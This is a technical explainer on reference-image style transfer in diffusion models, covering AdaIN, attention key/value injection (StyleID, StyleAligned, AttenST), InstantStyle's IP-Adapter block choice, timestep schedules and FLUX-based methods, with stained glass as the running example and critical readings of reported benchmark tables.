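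AdaIN is also limited because it only multiplies a channel by a positive number and adds a constant, so the position with the highest value still has the highest value afterwards. Applied once, it can make the cat's existing outline darker and heavier, but it can't add a new line across a plain flank. Later layers can build new patterns from the rescaled ones, so it matters which layers AdaIN is applied at and how many times.

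Masui and colleagues tested the repeated version in Stable Diffusion. They applied AdaIN at every convolutional layer of the U-Net at each denoising step, and the photograph took on the reference's texture but kept its own colors. Matching the statistics of the latent directly didn't transfer the style, which they attribute to the latent having only four channels. Chung, Hyun and Heo (2024) still apply AdaIN to the initial noise latent in *Style Injection in Diffusion*, because they want the reference's colors. Matching statistics therefore transfers different properties depending on where in the model it is done.

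None of these experiments tested leaded glass. They provide evidence that injection transfers color and local texture, which could include short dark strokes between bright patches. A network of lead lines that encloses every pane and follows the cat's body also depends on either features that keep their spatial positions or what the generator has learned about how such windows look.

### Copying keys and values from an inverted image

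Self-attention provides features that keep their place. For the first task, restyling a photograph of a cat, the method of Chung and colleagues, which later papers call StyleID, works as follows:

1. Invert both images. Run the sampler backward from each clean latent to noise, so that denoising from that noise approximately recreates the image.
2. At every step, store the keys and values of the stained-glass image and the queries of the photograph in the chosen self-attention layers.
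3. Take the photograph's noise and use AdaIN to give it the channel statistics of the reference's noise.
4. Denoise from there. In decoder layers 6 to 11, replace the keys and values with the stored ones from the reference.
5. Decode the final latent as usual.

In step 4, attention matches each position on the cat to similar places in the reference and gives it their values. A position on the cat's outline might match a lead line, and one on its smooth flank might match a pane. This is an advantage over AdaIN, which applies the same adjustment to both positions.

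With plain substitution, *Style Injection in Diffusion* reports, local textures transfer well but the content suffers and the colors clash. AdaIN on the initial noise is the remedy for the colors. The other two remedies change the attention formula:

$$\tilde{Q} = \gamma\,Q_{\text{photo}} + (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{current}}, \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tau\,\tilde{Q}K_{\text{ref}}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\text{ref}}$$

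The current queries come from the picture in progress, which becomes less like the photograph as the reference's features accumulate. Blending in the photograph's own queries keeps the cat in place. The default $\gamma$ is 0.75, and a lower value transfers more of the style.

Queries from one image match keys from another less well, so substituting the keys lowers the attention scores. Chung and colleagues compensate by multiplying the scores by $\tau = 1.5$. If three reference positions scored 0, 1 and 2, this factor would raise the best match's weight from 0.67 to 0.79, and the output would blend the positions less.

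Inversion is a weak point in this procedure. Each backward step needs the model's noise prediction at the noisier latent, which hasn't been computed yet. The usual method, DDIM inversion, substitutes the prediction at the cleaner latent, and the errors accumulate. *InstantStyle* (Wang, Spinelli and colleagues, 2024) shows a real photograph that lost fine detail when inverted and regenerated. This loss matters because a style reference has to supply texture.

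In *AttenST*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accurate inversion matters. Their method for SDXL also substitutes keys and values, but it repeats each inversion step five times, using its latest estimate of the noisier latent to improve the next. They scored style with FID, here the distance between the outputs and the style images, and content with LPIPS, the visual difference from the photograph. Lower is better for both. Compared with ordinary inversion, repeating the steps lowered FID from 24.1 to 18.6 and raised LPIPS only from 0.452 to 0.467, so more accurate inversion transferred much more style with little loss of content.

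### StyleAligned and the second task

Hertz, Voynov and colleagues (2023), in *Style Aligned Image Generation via Shared Attention*, start from a different problem. If a user asks SDXL for several objects "in minimal origami style", each picture interprets the phrase differently. Their method, StyleAligned, generates the pictures together and lets each one attend to the first. The new picture keeps its own keys and values and adds those of the reference to the list:

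$$\mathrm{Attention}\!\left(\hat{Q},\ \begin{bmatrix}K_{\text{ref}}\\ \hat{K}\end{bmatrix},\ \begin{bmatrix}V_{\text{ref}}\\ V\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

The hats mean that AdaIN has given the picture's queries and keys the statistics of the reference's. Without this, the pictures in a set matched much less well. Hertz and colleagues suspect that too little attention flowed to the reference. Suppose that a position's own picture offers a key with a score of 3 and the reference offers one with a score of 0. The reference then gets 5% of the attention. If normalization raises its score to 2, it gets 27%. (These scores are invented.)

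To use an existing stained-glass image as the reference, the user inverts it with a caption such as "a stained-glass window of a lily" and then generates "a stained-glass window of a cat" alongside it. The cat can take any pose because the method needs no content photograph. The user can loosen the style match by sharing attention in fewer of SDXL's 70 self-attention layers.

Hertz and colleagues tested 100 styles with four objects each. StyleAligned made the pictures in each set much more consistent than prompts alone did, but they matched their object descriptions somewhat less well. When every picture could attend to every other, consistency rose further and the text match fell further. In one such set, a unicorn took on the green of a toy dinosaur. A high consistency score can therefore reflect leakage between pictures as well as a shared style.

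### An image embedding for one block

InstantStyle avoids inversion entirely. It uses IP-Adapter, a small trained addition to the model that turns CLIP's embedding of a reference image into extra keys and values for cross-attention:

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{Attention}(Q, K_{\text{text}}, V_{\text{text}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K_{\text{img}}, V_{\text{img}})$$

The ordinary IP-Adapter does this in every cross-attention block, and the user has to adjust $\lambda$ for each reference. If $\lambda$ is too high, the prompt loses influence and objects from the reference appear. If it is too low, the style is faint. Wang and colleagues instead set $\lambda$ to 1 in `up_blocks.0.attentions.1`, the group that several methods link to style in SDXL, and to 0 everywhere else. In their examples, this removed most of the leakage without further tuning. They also trained an adapter from scratch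 on 4 million image-text pairs for the style group alone and got similar pictures.

They offer a second technique for removing the reference's content, which relies on CLIP's shared space for images and text:

$$e = E_{\text{img}}(\text{reference}) - \beta\,E_{\text{text}}(\text{content})$$

Content is usually easier to name than style, so for a stained glass window with a saint, the text to subtract might be "a saint". In one of the study's examples, subtracting more and more of "balloons, white cat" removed those objects from the output. The user still has to find a suitable $\beta$ by hand. The choice of words would also matter, because subtracting "a church window" could easily remove part of the stained glass along with the church.

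The study presents pictures instead of scores, and the researchers call their preference for the style group alone subjective. They also found that layout sometimes seemed to be part of the style, as in a paper cut with a round outline. Adding the embedding to the layout group, `down_blocks.2.attentions.1`, preserved the round shape but also transferred other content from the reference. Lead lines could be similar, since they are partly material and partly structure. For stained glass, a sensible first test is to compare the style group alone with both groups, counting how often the cat has closed panes and how often the reference's subject appears.

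### Which blocks leak content

Content leakage is the main failure of every method that copies features from an image, and the evidence on its source is fairly consistent for U-Nets. Wang and colleagues cite *Visual Style Prompting with Swapping Self-Attention*, which found that the up-blocks reflect style while the middle and down-blocks leak content. Huang and colleagues found much the same in SDXL. Substituting keys and values in all self-attention layers brought in content from the style image, and substituting them only in the down-blocks added some style but damaged the photograph's structure. Substituting them only in the up-blocks gave the best results.

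They then tested the six groups of transformer layers in the up-blocks separately and in combination. ArtFID combines the other two scores as (1 + LPIPS) × (1 + FID):

| Groups that received the reference's keys and values | FID (style) | LPIPS (content) | ArtFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 | 0.577 | 36.7 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.539 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 0.480 | 32.3 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 0.460 | 30.3 |
| 5 and 6 | 18.6 | 0.467 | 28.7 |
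| 4 to 6 | 18.4 | 0.492 | 28.8 |
| 2 to 6 | 18.5 | 0.509 | 29.4 |

Substituting features in group 1 alone changed the photograph more than substituting them in groups 2 to 6, yet transferred less style. Extending the substitution from groups 5 and 6 to groups 2 to 6 raised LPIPS by 0.042 and left FID almost unchanged. Substitution in the earlier groups therefore mostly removed content from the photograph.

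If Huang and colleagues number the groups in order, InstantStyle's style group is number 2, which did poorly here. Both results can hold because the methods insert different kinds of features. InstantStyle's CLIP embedding summarizes the whole reference image. The model has to turn that summary into an appearance, so a fairly early group with a broad influence on color and material suits it. Self-attention features represent individual parts of the image, and at the coarse resolution of the early groups, each part is large enough to contain a piece of an object. AttenST inserts both kinds of features and feeds its CLIP embedding of the style into the first up-sampling blocks.

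Leakage depends on more than where the features enter. StyleAligned shares attention in all 70 layers, yet it leaked less than fine-tuning in Hertz and colleagues' examples. This is probably partly because each picture keeps its own keys and values, so attention can favor those where nothing in the reference fits.

FID doesn't detect leakage reliably, because the style images contain objects too. If the model copied a saint from the reference, its output would be more similar to a collection of church windows, which could improve the score. A direct test is to choose a reference with a conspicuous subject, such as a stained-glass ship, use it to generate 40 images of cats, and count how many contain a ship. Repeating this with an abstract panel would show how much of the style transfers when the reference has no subject to leak.

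### Trading content for style

Kulkarni's May 2026 study examines StyleID's setting $\gamma$, which StyleID keeps the same at every layer and step although layout settles early in denoising. Kulkarni lowered $\gamma$ from 0.75 to 0.375 over the 50 steps, which protects the photograph's layout at first and allows more style later. Each row of the table covers 800 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, made from 20 photographs and 40 paintings. ControlNet is an added network that here makes the layout follow a depth map of the photograph.

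| Setting | FID (style) | LPIPS (content) | ArtFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ fixed at 0.75 | 18.135 | 0.505 | 28.806 |
| $\gamma$ fixed at 0.50 | 16.572 | 0.561 | 27.430 |
| Rising from 0.375 to 0.75, linear | 17.735 | 0.523 | 28.530 |
| Falling, linear | 16.250 | 0.570 | 27.089 |
| Falling, quadratic | 16.515 | 0.557 | 27.270 |
| Falling, cosine | 16.124 | 0.575 | 26.976 |
| Falling, square root | 16.067 | 0.582 | 26.995 |
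| Falling, linear, with ControlNet falling over the steps | 16.476 | 0.555 | 27.183 |
| Falling, square root, with ControlNet falling over the steps | 16.285 | 0.564 | 27.036 |

The best schedule lowers ArtFID by 6.4% from the default. Fixing $\gamma$ at 0.50 gives about three quarters of that gain, so most of the improvement is a move toward more style and less content. A schedule is an advance only if it beats a fixed value on both FID and LPIPS. Kulkarni claims this for the last row of the table, but that row's LPIPS of 0.564 is slightly worse than the 0.561 for a fixed 0.50. The quadratic schedule does win on both, as does the linear one with ControlNet, but by at most 0.1 in FID and 0.006 in LPIPS. The study also tests no fixed value below 0.50, and a fixed 0.4 might come close to the cosine schedule.

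Kulkarni says the two best schedule shapes, cosine and square-root, work because they protect the content in the earliest steps. That explanation doesn't fit both, because after a tenth of the steps the cosine schedule has completed 2% of its drop and the square-root schedule 32%, yet their ArtFID scores are nearly the same. The evidence for falling schedules over rising ones is stronger. Falling schedules had lower (better) ArtFID in every comparison, whether they varied over steps or layers, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 too. Their scores are better partly because they transfer more style, since the rising schedules kept more of the photograph.

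*DiffuseST* (Hu, Zhuang and Gao, 2024) injects features from the photograph for the first 80% of denoising, then keys and values from the style image for the last 20%. An embedding of the style image replaces the text prompt throughout, so the style has some influence before the switch. Injecting the keys and values that late seems risky for stained glass if the panes have to reshape the cat's surface, because by then only fine detail can still change. *TRACE* (October 2026) also varies its attention control over time.

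AttenST sets the balance before denoising begins by mixing the photograph's statistics into AdaIN, with a weight of 0.4 for the photograph and 0.6 for the reference. For the channel in the earlier example, the target mean is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8 and the target deviation is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, so the value 3 becomes 6 instead of 8. Replacing this mixture with ordinary AdaIN worsened both FID and LPIPS.

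It is unclear how much AttenST improves on StyleID. Kulkarni's comparison lists nearly equal ArtFID scores, 28.693 for AttenST and 28.801 for StyleID. But Huang and colleagues, who developed AttenST, got 31.613 when they ran StyleID on their own randomly selected images, so the 28.801 comes from a different test. Their 30 raters also preferred AttenST, scoring it 4.32 out of 5 for style against StyleID's 4.09, and 4.15 for content against 3.89. Since these ratings cover only 10 pairs of images, they support a modest advantage at most. Huang and colleagues add that AttenST can miss parts of very abstract styles and depends on what the base model has learned.

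### Reference features in diffusion transformers

The rule to inject in the up-blocks does not carry over directly to a diffusion transformer such as FLUX.1, which processes the picture at one resolution throughout. *AlignedGen* (2025) adds that the early attention-control methods assumed separate self-attention and cross-attention, and offers an attention-sharing module for transformers. The basic operation still makes sense in joint attention, where one can replace or extend the keys and values of the image tokens and leave those of the text tokens unchanged. One new complication is that FLUX.1 encodes each token's position in its queries and keys. A token at the top left of the cat picture may therefore attend more to the top left of the reference regardless of what is there, which would copy the reference's layout.

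Stable Flow, a 2024 method for editing images with FLUX.1, suggests one way to choose the layers. It identifies "vital" layers by skipping each layer in turn and measuring how much the image changes. To edit a picture, it injects the picture's attention features in the vital layers only, so that the parts the user didn't ask to change stay the same. This shows that feature injection in a few selected layers can work without a U-Net. But Stable Flow is designed to preserve content, and a layer that matters for the whole image probably carries content as well as style. For style injection, a better starting point would be the layers that rank high for the style words and low for the content words, followed by a leakage test.

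*RegionRoute* addresses a related problem, which is where in the picture a style goes. Asked to turn only the cat into pixel art, FLUX.1 Kontext often restyles the whole image. The researchers took 150 photographs, had Kontext restyle each one completely in four styles, and pasted only the target object back into the original. They then trained small LoRA additions on the resulting 600 examples for 5,000 steps on one GPU. The training loss was

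$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{focus}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cover}}$$

The focus loss is small when image tokens' attention to the style words has the same distribution as the object's mask. The cover loss applies to each position separately, so the attention can't concentrate on one ear and miss the rest of the cat.

A vision-language model judged the results on photographs from COCO that the researchers hadn't used in training:

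| Model | Object in the target style | Background in the target style |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 63% | 44% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 98% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 inpainting | 36% | 1% |
| *RegionRoute* | 73% | 7% |

Training cut the spill into the background from 44% to 7%, and the trained model styled the object somewhat more often. Results on two other datasets were similar. The contribution of the attention losses is less clear. On COCO, the squared error in the background was 0.0729 with both losses, 0.0730 without the cover loss and 0.0740 without the focus loss. Removing the LoRA additions from the double-stream blocks raised it to 0.1409, and removing them from the single-stream blocks raised it to 0.2284. So most of the improvement in the background seems to come from training both kinds of block on the pasted examples.

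The trained model still misses small or partly hidden objects, and it sometimes restyles things that touch the target or lie inside it, such as a person in a car. A stained-glass cat on a cushion could easily end up with a stained-glass cushion. The style also comes from words, and pixel art, cyberpunk, expressionism and line art each have their own LoRA. The researchers leave styles from example images to future work, so to confine a reference window's style to one object in FLUX.1, you would have to combine this training with one of the injection methods.

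### Cost and reliability compared with prompts and fine-tuning

Prompting for a style adds no computation. Injection adds the inversion and a second set of features to compute for each image, while fine-tuning does most of its computation at the beginning. Huang and colleagues timed several methods on an RTX 3090 graphics card, including InST, which learns a text embedding for each style image. The figure for StyleAligned comes from Hertz and colleagues, who used a faster A100.

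| Method | Preparation for a new style | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleID | Invert the reference | 15.9 seconds per image |
| AttenST | Invert the reference with repeated steps | 21.8 seconds per image |
| StyleAligned | None if it generates the reference itself | 29 seconds for four images |
| InST | Optimize an embedding | 824 seconds for one image |

InST's figure is for a single picture. If the user keeps the learned embedding and makes 100 pictures with it, the optimization averages about 8 seconds per picture, so learning a style can be faster for a large series.

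The best evidence on reliability is a user study by Hertz and colleagues. They compared StyleAligned with two methods, DreamBooth-LoRA and a version of StyleDrop, that they used to fine-tune SDXL on one reference image for 400 steps. They asked 100 people which set of pictures had the more consistent style and better matched the text. People chose StyleAligned over DreamBooth-LoRA in 61.3% of 800 answers, and over StyleDrop on SDXL in 67.1%. The fine-tuned models sometimes repeated the reference's subject, such as an owl or a woman with dogs.

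The comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because a single image doesn't show which features belong to the owl and which to the style. Fine-tuning on a dozen windows of different subjects could capture what they have in common, which an injection method that takes one reference can't do. The study also didn't ask people to compare StyleAligned with plain prompting.

To render a cat in stained glass, a prompt is the obvious first attempt, since most models were trained on many images of church windows. A reference image is worth the extra time when the user wants the style of one particular window, or when the prompt keeps producing a window behind the cat instead of a cat made of stained glass. An abstract panel is the safest reference, because any object in the reference may appear in the new picture.
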